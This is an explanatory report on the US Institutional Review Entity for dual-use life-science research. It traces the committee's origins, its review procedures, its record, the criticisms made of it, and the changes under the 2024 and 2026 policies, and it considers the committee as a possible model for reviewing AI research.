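# The Institutional Review Entity for dual-use life-science research as a model for reviewing AI research

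## How the 2014 policy created the committee and what it had to do

An Institutional Review Entity (IRE) is a committee of at least five people that reviews biology research at a US research institution when someone could misuse the results to cause serious harm. US policy calls such work dual use research of concern (DURC). The committee decides whether a project is DURC and, if so, drafts the conditions for carrying out the work and communicating its results. The US government created the IRE in a September 2014 policy and kept it, with changed duties, in the 2024 and 2026 policies.

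AI developers face a similar problem. They do legitimate research that other people could use to cause harm, and their own staff hold much of the knowledge needed to judge the risk. The IRE was one government's answer to this problem in biology. Each institution reviews its own scientists' work under common rules, and a government agency checks the result. The policy has required these committees since 2015, so researchers can study their record as well as their design.

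### From the Fink report to the 2014 policy

The idea of having local committees look for misuse goes back to *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, a 2004 report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Most people call it the Fink report, after the geneticist Gerald Fink, who chaired the committee that wrote it. The committee found that no review body anywhere had the authority to judge, before an experiment began, whether its potential for misuse outweighed its benefits. It named seven classes of "experiments of concern", such as those that would make a vaccine ineffective or a pathogen more transmissible, and proposed sending them to Institutional Biosafety Committees (IBCs) for review. IBCs already reviewed the safety of laboratory work with recombinant DNA, which is DNA combined from different sources. About 400 of them had registered with the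 National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research.

Under the proposal, a scientist would mark on the usual IBC form whether a project fell into one of the seven classes. The IBC would clear most projects and refer the difficult ones to a national panel, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, and possibly to the NIH director, for approval or refusal. The National Academies wanted early review because researchers have often described their work to colleagues and at meetings by the time a paper reaches a journal. They also wanted review to cover private and public laboratories, whoever paid for the research. The 2014 policy kept the local committee and the early review, but it left out the national panel with the power to refuse projects and made the duty to review depend on federal funding.

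The government acted on one recommendation at once, chartering the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in March 2004, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research*. Compulsory review of experiments came much later, after a dispute over bird flu.

In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on H5N1 avian influenza viruses they had altered to spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in influenza research. That December the NSABB advised the journals to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. It met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised manuscripts, according to an archived NIH list of statements, and this time it favoured publication. The US health secretary accepted its advice on 20 April, which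 NIH's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities* lists alongside the new federal policy on such research. Both papers came out that year. The debate began only after the experiments were done and the manuscripts written, which Fink's committee had hoped to avoid.

The government issued its first DURC policy on 29 March 2012, the day the NSABB's meeting opened. Akst reported it the next day in *Risky Research Review*, mentioning the months of debate over H5N1. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) required each federal agency to screen the life-science projects it funded or conducted, including both new proposals and progress reports, for research that met the DURC definition. The agency then had to agree on protective measures with the scientist or the institution. If ordinary measures fell short, it could ask the researchers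 to redact a publication, or it could classify the research or refuse or end the funding.

Institutions had no committee of their own under this arrangement. The companion policy that later created these committees was still in development in June 2012, according to *Dual Use Research of Concern* (Patterson, 2012), a talk by an NIH official to university research administrators. The government published a draft in February 2013 and the final text on 24 September 2014. The White House announcement, *Strengthening Safety and Security across the U.S. Life Sciences Research Enterprise*, also cited a recent series of accidents at US laboratories. Institutions had a year to prepare before the rules took effect on 24 September 2015.

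### Three tests for a project

The 2014 *Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern* kept the scope of the 2012 policy. A project had to meet three tests to count as dual use research of concern (DURC).

The first test was whether the research involved any of 15 listed agents and toxins. The list included highly pathogenic avian influenza virus, Ebola virus, the two smallpox viruses, the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague, and botulinum neurotoxin in any quantity. All 15 already came under the federal select agent regulations, which control who may hold dangerous pathogens and how they must secure them. Those regulations do not cover research information, and the DURC policies were meant to fill that gap.

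Second came a list of seven effects. A project met this test if it produced, aimed to produce, or could reasonably be expected to produce at least one of them:

- making the agent or toxin more harmful
- disrupting immunity or a vaccine against it, without a clinical or agricultural justification
- making it resistant to useful drugs or preventive measures, or harder to detect
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate
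- changing its host range or the tissues it infects
- making a host population more susceptible to it
- creating or reconstituting a listed agent that is extinct or eradicated.

The third test was whether the research met the definition of DURC. This covered life-science research that, based on current understanding, could reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, information, products or technologies that someone could *directly* misapply to pose "a significant threat with broad potential consequences". The threat could be to national security, public health and safety, crops, animals, the environment or materiel (supplies and equipment). This test required reviewers to judge what other people might do with the results, whereas the first two mostly involved checking a project against a list, although the second also called for some prediction.

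NIH's *Tools for the Identification, Assessment, Management, and Responsible Communication of Dual Use* (2014), an optional guide for the committees, broke that judgement into smaller questions: how new the information is, how much skill and equipment misuse would take, whether someone could misuse the results as they stand or only after further advances, and whether countermeasures exist and people can get them. NIH recommended answers in words such as "highly likely" and warned that nobody can put risks and benefits on a common scale. It also acknowledged that committee members might be more used to assessing the benefits of research than its risks.

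The policy left out a good deal of biological research. NIH listed officially recognised weakened strains, work with genes from a listed agent, and computer modelling of such an agent's biology as exclusions. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014), which answered comments on the draft, explains the narrow scope. Review for misuse would be new to many institutions, so the government preferred to begin with a well-defined subset and consider widening it later. Of 18 comments on widening the scope, 11 were for keeping it as proposed or narrowing it, and seven were for broadening it. One commenter suggested dropping the agent list and reviewing any project that might produce one of the seven effects. The government kept the list, which later drew criticism.

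### Whom the policy bound

The policy applied to any US institution that received federal money for life-science research of any kind and also conducted or sponsored research with at least one listed agent. The institution had to review all its work with listed agents, including projects that a company or foundation paid for. "Institution" covered companies as well as universities. The policy applied to a foreign institution only if the federal money went to research with a listed agent.

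A firm that took no federal life-science money could run the same experiment without having to review it. The government only "strongly encouraged" such institutions to set up similar procedures.

An institution that broke the rules could lose current or future federal funding, including funding for life-science research outside the offending project. Applicants for federal life-science money had to certify that they complied. Three commenters were confused about the IRE's role in enforcement, so the Office of Science and Technology Policy clarified in the final text that the institution, not the IRE, is responsible for compliance.

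### The committee and its neighbours

The government let each institution choose whether to set up a new committee as its IRE, give the job to an existing one such as its IBC (adding members where necessary), or use an outside committee, such as one at a neighbouring university or one run by a commercial firm. Of the 19 comments on using IBCs, 12 said this would burden institutions less than a separate body. Four opposed the idea or asked for more information, raising concerns that IBC members might lack the expertise or the time.

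Whatever its form, the IRE needed at least five members. Together they needed enough breadth to assess the institution's research, and some had to know the relevant federal policies and understand risk assessment, biosafety and biosecurity. A member who took part in the project under review, or had a direct financial interest in it, had to step aside except to answer the committee's questions. The policy did not require members from outside the institution. NIH thought working scientists were well placed to judge how easily someone could misuse a technical result, so it did not expect members to be experts in national security.

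*A Case Study Approach to the Institutional DURC Oversight Policy* (2015), by NIH and the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR), includes a training exercise in which the fictional Boyle University appoints such a committee. The five members, all university employees, are an immunologist as chair, a microbiologist who also chairs the institutional biosafety committee (IBC), a neurologist, the biosafety officer and the director of research compliance. Trainees then discuss whether the committee has the right members.

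The IRE resembles two older committees, the IBC and the institutional review board (IRB), which protects people who take part in research, but the resemblance is partly misleading.

| | IRE | IBC | IRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Misuse of the results | Accidents and exposure in the laboratory | Harm to the people under study |
| Members from outside the institution | No requirement | At least two | At least one |
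| Power over a project | Classifies it and drafts conditions, which a federal agency approves | Approves or refuses it | Approves it, requires changes or refuses it |

Under the Common Rule, the federal regulation on human-subjects research, an IRB should not count the possible long-range effects of applying new knowledge among the risks it weighs, but an IRE exists to consider those effects.

When the same people served as both IBC and IRE, NIH's *USG Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences DURC* advised them to keep the two bodies' meetings, procedures and minutes separate. An IBC must release its minutes to the public on request, and federal rules encourage it to hold open meetings. Neither rule applied to an IRE. The public could ask an institution how its review process worked, but had no right under the policy to learn what the committee had decided about a particular project.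 This protected sensitive details but left outsiders little means of judging how well a committee did its job.

### From the scientist's report to an approved plan

The process began with the principal investigator (PI), the scientist who directs the project. The PI had to notify the IRE as soon as the research involved a listed agent, and again if it came to involve one of the seven effects or looked as if it might meet the DURC definition. The notification had to include the PI's view on whether any of the effects applied.

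The draft policy required the PI only to report the agent. The government asked for comments on having PIs also assess the research, and nine of 14 comments supported the change. Two institutions that already ran such reviews reported that involving the PI improved both the review and compliance. Four comments opposed the change, arguing that the assessment was subjective and that PIs lacked the expertise to make it. The final policy required the PI to make an initial assessment and the IRE to make the final one. The process still depended on PIs to report their research, a weakness that critics later raised, although federal agencies continued to do their own screening of the projects they funded.

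The IRE then made three determinations, one for each test. It checked that the project used a listed agent. It reviewed the PI's assessment and decided whether any of the seven effects applied. If none did, the review ended and the funding agency received no notice, but the PI had to keep watching for changes. If at least one applied, the IRE assessed the risks and decided whether the project was DURC.

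The institution had 30 days from the review to notify the funding agency of any project that met the first two tests, even one that the IRE had decided was not DURC. NIH's *Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences* (2014), a set of model cases, gives the example of a drug company whose tests of new antibiotics against the bacterium that causes tularemia may produce resistant strains. The IRE finds that a listed effect applies, but decides that the project is not DURC because other drugs would probably still work and the company will destroy the strains without studying them further. The agency receives the decision and the reasons for it, so it has a chance to catch a committee that classifies too leniently.

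If a project was DURC, the IRE then identified its benefits and drafted a risk mitigation plan, which set out the conditions for doing and communicating the work. The institution had 90 days from the DURC finding to send the draft to the funding agency. The agency had to give a first response within 30 days of receiving the draft and finalize the plan within 60. Two commenters had asked for a time limit on the agencies. The DURC work was not to go ahead until the agency approved the plan.

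Another of NIH's model cases, on botulinum toxin, shows what a plan might contain. The staff must keep their DURC training up to date and test the toxins they produce against the existing antitoxin. The PI and university officials must meet before any public communication of the results, and the funding agency sees every manuscript before publication.

The IRE had to review every active plan at least once a year. The institution had to report any change in a project's status or plan within 30 days, and the agency had to approve any change to a plan. The institution also had to let PIs appeal DURC findings internally, but it could choose the form of the appeal process.

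The policy required review by the time the research began, rather than before a scientist applied for a grant. The government agreed with the argument, made in eight of 13 comments on the timing, that much of the effort of earlier review would be wasted because agencies fund only some of the proposals they receive.

### An avian influenza project, step by step

Suppose a university virologist plans an NIH-funded study of how a highly pathogenic avian influenza virus might become able to spread between mammals.

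The virus is on the list, so the virologist must notify the IRE. She must also check the project against the seven effects, and she finds that at least two apply: increased transmissibility and a changed host range. The answer can depend on details of the design. In a sample form that ASPR published for a different H5N1 project, the answer to the same question is "No" because that project's mutations weaken the virus and reduce its transmission. The IRE in this example agrees that both effects apply. After discussing how someone might misuse the findings and what vaccines and drugs are available, it concludes that the project meets the DURC definition.

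The deadlines run from that finding:

- **Day 0:** The IRE finds that the project is DURC. The virologist may not start the DURC part of the work.
- **By day 30:** The university notifies NIH. It names the grant, the PI and the agent, and explains which effects it expects and why the IRE reached its finding.
- **By day 90:** The university sends NIH a draft risk mitigation plan, which the IRE has worked out with the virologist.
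- **By day 120:** NIH gives its first response.
- **By day 150:** NIH completes the plan, and the work can begin under its terms.

The 30-day notice falls within the 90 days for the draft, so the rules allow at most 150 days (90 plus 60) between the finding and an approved plan. The whole review could take longer, because the policy set no limit on how long an IRE could take to reach its finding. It could also be much shorter; in the Boyle University exercise, the agency approves the plan three weeks after receiving it.

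If a foundation had paid for the project, the university would still have notified NIH. NIH would have referred the case to a suitable federal agency, which would have handled the plan.

In this example NIH, as the funder, makes the final decision on the project's classification as well as the plan. Under the 2014 policy, an agency could disagree with an IRE about whether the seven effects applied or whether a project was DURC. The agency had to consult the institution before making its final determination.

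The DURC label did not by itself forbid anything. NIH expected that institutions could carry out most DURC while managing its risks, and that scientists would publish the great majority of the findings. If an IRE thought the only adequate measure was to drop the work or keep the results unpublished, the policy suggested, but did not require, that it consult the funding agency. The agency could use the stronger measures of the 2012 policy, including ending the funding. The foundation's project would have no federal grant to end, so the government's leverage would come from the university's other federal funding.

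## What practice and the 2017 National Academies report showed

Institutions had to have their IREs running by September 2015, but they published little about what the committees did. Outsiders know the system mainly from a few published procedures, some government workshops, a 2017 study by the National Academies and a 2024 survey of biosafety staff.

### How two universities organised the work

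The biosafety office at Johns Hopkins University manages the university's IRE. A PI notifies that office, which passes the notification to the members, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Institutional Review Entity (DURC)*, a web page for the university's researchers. The review then follows the federal steps and deadlines. In January 2021 the committee had eight members, all of whom worked for Johns Hopkins: the biosafety director, a virologist, a geneticist, the vice provost for research, the chief risk officer, the head of research administration, the export control officer and a university lawyer. The committee had more administrators and lawyers than the fictional one at Boyle University, and the export control officer was probably the closest it had to a security specialist.

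The University of Utah worked through its existing biosafety committee. Its *Dual Use Research of Concern Policy and Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential* (2025) is a procedure of that committee and replaced a version dated July 2015, two months before the federal deadline.

Nobody appears to have counted how many institutions used their IBC in this way. *The Evolving Landscape of Institutional Biosafety Committees and Biosafety Programs*, a national survey, describes "vast differences" among IBCs, so two universities that both used their IBC this way could have produced quite different reviews. Some institutions had no IRE because they did no work with the listed agents.

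### What the National Academies committee found

The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) is the main outside assessment from these years, although the IRE was only part of its subject. The sponsors asked a committee to review DURC policy and possible ways to manage the spread of research findings. The committee held a public meeting in July 2016, less than ten months after IREs became compulsory, and a workshop in January 2017. It also commissioned papers on topics such as export controls and ethics. The committee relied mostly on expert opinion and published work rather than a sample of IRE decisions, and it was not asked to make recommendations.

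The National Academies committee judged that intervening early is likely to work better than intervening at publication, which supports the basic idea of institutional review. But it found no mechanism through which institutions could assess and share good practice, or take a hard case to a high-level panel, as they could with recombinant DNA. It also saw "serious questions" about whether PIs and IREs had the chance to gain the expertise they needed for their duties.

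The government brought institutions together in July 2015 and again in September 2017, less than two weeks after the report came out. NIH's *Stakeholder Engagement Workshop on Implementation of the USG Policy for Institutional Oversight* lists speakers from Kansas State, Wisconsin–Madison, Texas A&M and Colorado State on setting up an IRE. Such meetings may be useful, but they are not the standing arrangement the committee had in mind.

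The committee concluded that most life scientists knew little about biosecurity. Their training rarely covered it unless they worked with select agents, and even then it focused on accidents. Tim Stearns, a Stanford biologist who wrote one of the commissioned papers, reported that few faculty in his own highly regarded department knew of the NSABB. This was his personal impression, and he complained that there was little data on what scientists understand.

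The committee also found gaps in coverage. The policy did not apply to amateur biologists or to firms without federal funds. Its definition missed concerns in newer fields such as synthetic biology, genome editing and computational modelling, but it may have restricted some work with select agents more than security required.

The report's findings on publication concern journals and government more than IREs. The committee found no consistent policy among journals and no systematic way for editors to get advice from government experts. The First Amendment strongly limits the government's power to restrict results it did not fund. In practice, restrictions were rare. The White House science office told the committee in June 2017 that no agency had reported using voluntary redaction in a risk mitigation plan under the 2012 policy. Philip Campbell of *Nature* said that six papers in 2015 and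 2016 had needed a technical assessment for dual-use risk, and that the journal had rejected none on those grounds.

These numbers could mean that dangerous papers are very rare or that editors fail to recognise them. The committee declined to choose between these explanations because nobody collects figures across journals on papers that editors reject or change for security reasons. It also could not judge the full extent of safety and security lapses in laboratories, because the United States had no comprehensive system for reporting them.

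The committee found that no international organisation was systematically addressing how dual-use research is communicated. Piers Millett, a biosecurity consultant, told it that many governments knew little about the issue or thought it irrelevant to them, and that some developing countries suspected the United States of protecting its technological lead. However well an American university runs its IRE, the same experiment can go unreviewed in a country with no such rules, unless American money funds it.

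### What the data say about performance

NIH's *DURC Stakeholder Meeting Summary*, written after the 2015 workshop, predicted that "very few projects" would meet the definition of DURC. Funding agencies should be able to check this against the notices that institutions sent them, but there appears to be no public total of those notices or of the projects that IREs classified as DURC. In 2026 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the health department reported the number of projects involving certain higher-risk pathogens to federal stakeholders but not more widely.

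The best available evidence is a survey by Gillum, Tran and colleagues (2024), reported in *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*. They sent questions to 1,096 biosafety and biosecurity staff in March and April 2024, while the 2014 policy still applied. About half replied, 520 of them in the United States. On average, respondents rated the DURC policy 2.80 out of 5 for reducing risk, slightly below the middle of the scale. The table gives average answers for three kinds of employer.

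| Answers in the survey by Gillum and colleagues | Academic | Government | Commercial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's effectiveness in reducing risk (5 = extremely effective) | 2.78 | 2.97 | 2.92 |
| Financial support for DURC oversight (5 = excellent) | 2.13 | 2.77 | 2.25 |
| Difficulty of administering the policy (5 = extremely difficult) | 2.96 | 2.61 | 2.80 |
| Policy's impact on research (5 = extremely positive) | 3.00 | 3.57 | 3.42 |
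| Workplace also reviews experiments outside the policy | 52% | 40% | 28% |

These are the opinions of people who help run the system and might be expected to think well of it. The commercial group was small (25 people answered the last question), and the survey counted respondents rather than institutions.

One survey result suggests that institutions and the government may interpret the same rules differently. Since 2017 the health department had run a separate review, P3CO, of funding proposals for work on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. These are pathogens that could cause a pandemic and that researchers have made more transmissible or more virulent. In the survey, 64 people from at least 49 institutions said that their workplace did such research, but only three institutions had ever submitted a project for the federal review. Gillum and colleagues offer several explanations but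 could not tell which is right: the respondents may define the research more broadly than the department does, most of the work may have no federal funding, or the department may be missing most of it.

The P3CO review has some published outcomes. ASPR's *Research Reviews* records that reviewers found the enhanced-pathogen parts of two projects, referred in 2019 and 2024, unacceptable for funding as proposed. Nothing comparable exists for IREs as a group. No one seems to have given the same project to several IREs to see whether they would agree, though this would be a fairly easy way to test a process that depends on judgement.

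There is no good measure of whether IREs reduced the risk of misuse. Gillum and colleagues knew of no study that had followed the policy's effectiveness over time. Incident counts would not help much, because deliberate misuse is so rare. The National Academies committee knew of only one serious biosecurity incident in the United States, the anthrax letters of 2001, which came 14 years before the first compulsory IRE.

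### The criticisms and the replies to them

The most common complaint was about the fixed list of 15 agents. In 2001 Australian researchers described an altered mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice, and the paper did much to start the debate over dual-use biology. The 2014 policy would not have covered that experiment, because its list did not include mousepox or any coronavirus. Several speakers told the National Academies committee that the policy was both too narrow and too broad, since much work with listed agents is harmless.

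Defenders of the list saw it as a minimum, in line with the government's plan to start narrow, and some institutions went further. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Governance of Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* (2018), one participant said that institutions were using the list as a starting point and screening more of their research, and that scientists now came forward voluntarily for advice. The survey partly supports this. About half of the academic respondents reported reviews outside the policy, but only 20% of those in one-person biosafety teams did, so whether research on unlisted agents was reviewed depended a good deal on where a scientist worked.

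A second weakness was that the institution's process started with the PI. A scientist who had never heard of DURC would not report it, and Stearns thought many of his colleagues believed the rules were for other people, who worked on obviously worrying problems. Officials replied that institutions know their own research best and could compare PIs' reports with their select agent records, as a further check alongside the agencies' own screening. Comparing records works reasonably well for an Ebola laboratory but badly for a neuroscientist using too little botulinum toxin to fall under the select agent rules, and it cannot reveal an unexpected result that a PI keeps quiet about.

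The objection about self-interest is harder to answer. Research brings a university grants and prestige, and the university's own employees decide whether a project needs restrictions. Scientists may lean towards approval even when money isn't a factor. Duane Lindner and Winalee Carter of Sandia National Laboratories told the National Academies committee that researchers tend to overestimate the benefits of their work out of enthusiasm, and to discount the risks because they lack specific information about threats. Germany had a similar debate over whether to legislate or leave the matter to scientific bodies and research ethics committees. Salloch (2018), in *The dual use of research ethics committees*, argued that professional self-governance is not enough to preserve biosecurity.

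The conflict-of-interest rule and, above all, the funding agency's final say could limit leniency by IREs. But the agency's check was weaker when an IRE cleared a project, which is where leniency would do the most damage. NIH explained in its 2015 summary that when an IRE decided a project was not DURC, the work could begin at once, while the agency still had 30 days to respond. If the IRE found that none of the seven effects applied, the agency received no notice. This does not show that IREs were lenient, but outsiders would have had trouble finding out if they were.

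Critics also doubted that the reviewers knew enough about security. Stearns thought that relatively few practising scientists had the background to assess DURC. In the survey, about 70% of respondents spent at least three-quarters of their time on biosafety, which is mostly about accidents. NIH had never expected members to be security experts. Training and outside advice could supply some of the missing expertise, and the FBI had coordinators who dealt with scientists on security questions. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* suggests giving local committees access to a national panel for contentious cases. Better expertise would probably not end the disagreements, though. The National Academies committee observed that experts hold fundamentally different views of the threat.

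The last complaint was about burden, with botulinum toxin as the standard example. The policy covered any quantity of it, including Botox, so clinical researchers had to go through the IRE for studies that nobody expected to produce any of the seven effects. Participants at the 2015 workshop asked for an exemption. The government refused for the time being but promised to monitor the burden. The survey suggests that the policy was tolerable for most institutions. Academic staff rated its difficulty near the middle of the scale and its impact on research as exactly neutral, though a survey of researchers whose projects were delayed might have produced less favourable ratings. Academic respondents were less satisfied with financial support for DURC oversight, which they rated at 2.13, against 2.87 for the select agent programme, which is a legal requirement.

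### The advisory board's proposals of 2023

In January 2020 the health department asked the NSABB to evaluate both the DURC policies and the P3CO review. The pandemic interrupted the work, and the board resumed it in February 2022 under an updated charge, according to the Congressional Research Service (2023). Two working groups produced a draft report with 13 recommendations in January 2023. The recommendations included covering a wider range of agents, defining the research more clearly, and setting out what investigators and institutions must do.

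The first of these proposals addressed the complaint about the list, and clearer definitions might reduce the differences in interpretation that the survey later suggested. Separately, GAO had again asked the health department to name one government body to assess the risk of leaving privately funded research without oversight, a request it first made in 2009.

The Center for Health Security's *Response to the NSABB Document* (2023), a letter from critics of the policy who had joined 29 others in proposing reforms the previous July, commended recommendations in the draft. Dev's *NSABB Recommends New Biosecurity Oversight Framework* reported that the board approved the report with minor changes on 27 January. NIH published the final version on 6 March. That September, the White House science office, OSTP, issued *Request for Information; Potential Changes to the Policies for Oversight* (2023),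 which invited public comment on changing both policies. The government announced a new policy covering both kinds of research in May 2024.

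## How the committee's role changed in 2024 and 2026

The May 2024 policy kept the IRE and gave it far more research to review. The July 2026 policy also kept the IRE, but changed its purpose from setting conditions for risky research to helping to show that a project does not belong to a class of research the government refuses to fund.

### One policy for two kinds of research

Until 2024, DURC oversight ran separately from P3CO (Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight), the health department's review of research on enhanced pandemic pathogens. P3CO followed guidance that OSTP issued in January 2017. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* recounts how P3CO grew out of the same 2012 bird flu papers.

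The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) joined the two reviews and sorted research into two categories.

Category 1 was DURC with a wider scope. It covered all select agents and toxins, all pathogens in NIH's highest risk group and most of those in the next group down, instead of only the original 15 agents. The list of effects grew from seven to nine, including making a harmless microbe virulent and producing a new toxin. The research still had to meet the DURC definition, which now covered results that someone could misuse after "only minor" modification.

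Category 2 covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPPs). These are pathogens that experiments have made more transmissible, more virulent or better able to evade existing immunity, so that they may threaten public health, the health system or national security. A virus taken from nature was not a PEPP, however dangerous it was. Category 2 also covered work with extinct pandemic pathogens, such as the 1918 influenza virus.

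The IRE handled both categories at first. It decided which one a project fell into, wrote a risk-benefit assessment and drafted a mitigation plan. For Category 1 projects, the funding agency then made the decision. For Category 2 projects, the agency had to send these documents to department-level reviewers, who were not allowed to report to the head of the body that might fund the work. The reviewers had to find, among other things, that no safer method could answer the question equally well and that the research was ethically justifiable.

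The timing of review also changed in 2024. The 2014 policy required review by the time the research began. Under the 2024 policy, the government asked PIs to flag possible Category 1 or 2 work in the proposal, and the IRE reviewed it once the agency had judged the science and was considering an award. Committees would not waste time on proposals that nobody was going to fund, and the agency would learn of the risks before committing money.

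The IRE also had to tell the agency whenever it decided that a flagged project fell outside both categories. This closed a gap in the 2014 rules and would have made lenient committees somewhat easier to spot, but it did not cover projects that a PI never flagged. Most of the other 2014 rules stayed, including the minimum of five members, the option of using an IBC and the PI's right to an internal appeal.

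The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) called the policy a major step forward. The people who had to apply it were less happy. In *NIH’s Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research*, West and Bohn (2025) expected a substantial increase in the number of projects IREs would have to evaluate, partly because the policy covered small amounts of toxins that earlier rules had exempted. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports on an October 2024 workshop with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers. The participants supported the policy's goals but found its wording vague, and one said that staff "literally don't know how to apply this". Another worried that two institutions would interpret the same rules very differently. Participants attended by invitation, so the workshop shows what concerned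 experienced staff but not how common those concerns were.

### Executive Order 14292

The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed OSTP to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), the order also called for guidance on suspending federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function" (DGOF) research in the United States and ending it in countries of concern and countries with inadequate oversight, and for a strategy on research conducted without federal funding.

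Sources disagree about whether the 2024 policy ever applied. The University of Michigan's *New Federal Policy on Research with Pathogens and Biological Toxins* (2025) announced that the policy had taken effect, and after the order the university asked its researchers to keep following it. Gillum and colleagues wrote that the president had rescinded the policy.

The 2024 policy never took effect for NIH-funded research, which makes up most of the research concerned. In January 2025, NIH (2025) explained how it would apply the policy from 6 May. On that day, NIH announced in *White House Issues Executive Order on Improving the Safety and Security* (2025) that the order superseded the policy's implementation at NIH, "previously set to take effect today". A day later, in its *Implementation Update* (2025), NIH withdrew the January notice and referred to the 2024 policy as "proposed". Whether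 the policy took effect at other agencies is less certain. The Congressional Research Service noted that none of them had issued guidance on the order by 9 May. The order itself called for a new policy but did not make clear what should apply until it arrived.

In June 2025 NIH began to end or suspend support for projects that met the order's definition, according to its second notice, *Implementation Update* (2025). NIH gave grantees 12 days to search their own research for further cases and accepted no requests for exceptions. The University of Minnesota's page for its researchers, *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*, warned that there was no clear guidance on how to show that a project fell outside the definition.

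The new policy should have been ready by early September 2025. The White House released it on 28 July 2026, nearly eleven months late.

### A ban on funding and a national board

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) prohibits federal funding for DGOF research. A project counts as DGOF if it could have "significant negative societal consequences" and it aims to produce, produces, or runs a "substantial risk" of producing one of seven outcomes in a biological agent. The policy also prohibits funding for life-science research in countries of concern, or by people and institutions of concern abroad.

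The seven outcomes closely follow the seven effects in the 2014 policy, but there is no longer a list of agents. The ban can apply to any microbe or toxin capable of causing harm, including mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. The harm no longer has to come from misuse, so reviewers must also consider accidents such as the uncontrolled spread of a virus.

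Research that "could potentially" lead to one of the outcomes is *potential* DGOF research. It can receive federal money only after a review confirms that it is not DGOF research. The policy does not clearly separate the two categories. It defines having "the potential" for an outcome as a likelihood that experts would consider non-trivial, but it does not define the "substantial risk" that brings a project under the ban. Reviewers should also weigh the value of any medical countermeasure against the possible harm, so a project's benefits may affect whether it counts as DGOF.

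A proposal now goes through five steps:

1. The PI assesses the proposal and states in writing whether it involves DGOF or potential DGOF research. An official contact at the institution certifies the application.
2. If the research may fall under either definition, the PI and the IRE write an initial risk-benefit analysis before they submit the proposal.
3. If the agency is considering the proposal for funding, the PI and the IRE write a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan.
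4. The independent third-party review body (ITPRB), a single board for the whole federal government, reviews the papers and makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.
5. The agency decides. If it funds the project, the IRE oversees the plan and evaluates it at least once a year.

The ITPRB resembles the national panel that Fink's committee wanted in 2004 and the 2014 policy left out, although the ITPRB can only advise. The funding agencies set it up, so it is "third-party" in the sense of being separate from the applicant and the individual funder, but not from the government. Its members must cover about 14 fields, including microbiology, cybersecurity, law enforcement and ethics. Intelligence and defence agencies can give it information that local committees have rarely had. The board can finish a review within 30 days in an emergency or when the research is critical to national security.

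If funded research may meet the DGOF definition at any point, the PI must stop at once and notify the IRE, the institution's contact and the agency within 24 hours. A PI or institution that fails to recognise and report such research can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. A scientist who honestly overlooks an unexpected result therefore risks the same loss of funding as one who lies in a proposal. This may lead some PIs to report more and others to avoid the field.

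The ITPRB may also audit up to 25% of each year's negative attestations, which are PIs' statements that their research is not DGOF or potential DGOF. This addresses a serious weakness of the 2014 system, in which outsiders had little chance of finding cases that an institution had wrongly cleared, though the board could choose to audit very few. Grant agreements must also make compliance material to the government's payment decisions under the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue people who obtain federal money by making false statements.

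### What is left for the committee

| | 2014 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One of 15 agents, one of seven effects, and the DURC definition | Category 1: longer agent list, nine effects, and the DURC definition. Category 2: research expected to create, use or transfer a PEPP or an extinct pandemic pathogen | Any biological agent, one of seven outcomes, and possible serious harm to society |
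| IRE's task | Classify the project and draft a plan | Classify the project, assess risks and benefits, and draft a plan | Write the risk-benefit assessment and plan with the PI |
| Outside decision-maker | Funding agency | Funding agency, after department-level review for Category 2 | Funding agency, on the ITPRB's advice |
| Penalty | Possible loss of current or future federal funding | Possible loss of current or future federal funding | Possible loss of current funding, and up to five years without federal life-science funds |
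| Appeal | Within the institution | Within the institution | None stated |

The risk mitigation plan has changed most. In 2014 it set out how scientists could conduct and communicate DURC. The 2026 plan must include changes to the experiment that ensure no DGOF research takes place, along with safeguards such as cybersecurity and limits on laboratory access. The policy states that the plan is not a way to accommodate DGOF research, or even potential DGOF research. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the document, which allows potential DGOF research after review and requires a plan for it.

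In 2014 the PI made a first assessment and the IRE made the institution's final one. Now the IRE writes its assessment "in conjunction with" the PI, and outsiders review the research later, through the ITPRB. The formal conflict-of-interest rule is stricter, since institutions must ensure that members have no conflicts with research they review, but it is awkward for a committee to help write the case for a project it is supposed to check. Members need expertise in the life sciences, and the government now encourages institutions to include people from the local community, which it did not do in 2014.

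The public will probably learn little more about individual committees than before. The 2024 policy would have made IREs publish their procedures, while the 2026 policy only requires them to keep records. The ITPRB must publish a yearly report on its recommendations. IBCs must post online the minutes of meetings held since June 2025, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*.

The policy is unclear about which institutions need an IRE. The section on responsibilities applies the requirement to institutions that propose or support federally funded research with the potential for DGOF. The section on implementation applies it to every institution that receives any federal life-science funding. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) takes the broader reading, under which a small college whose only federal life-science grant funds a songbird count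 would need a five-member committee.

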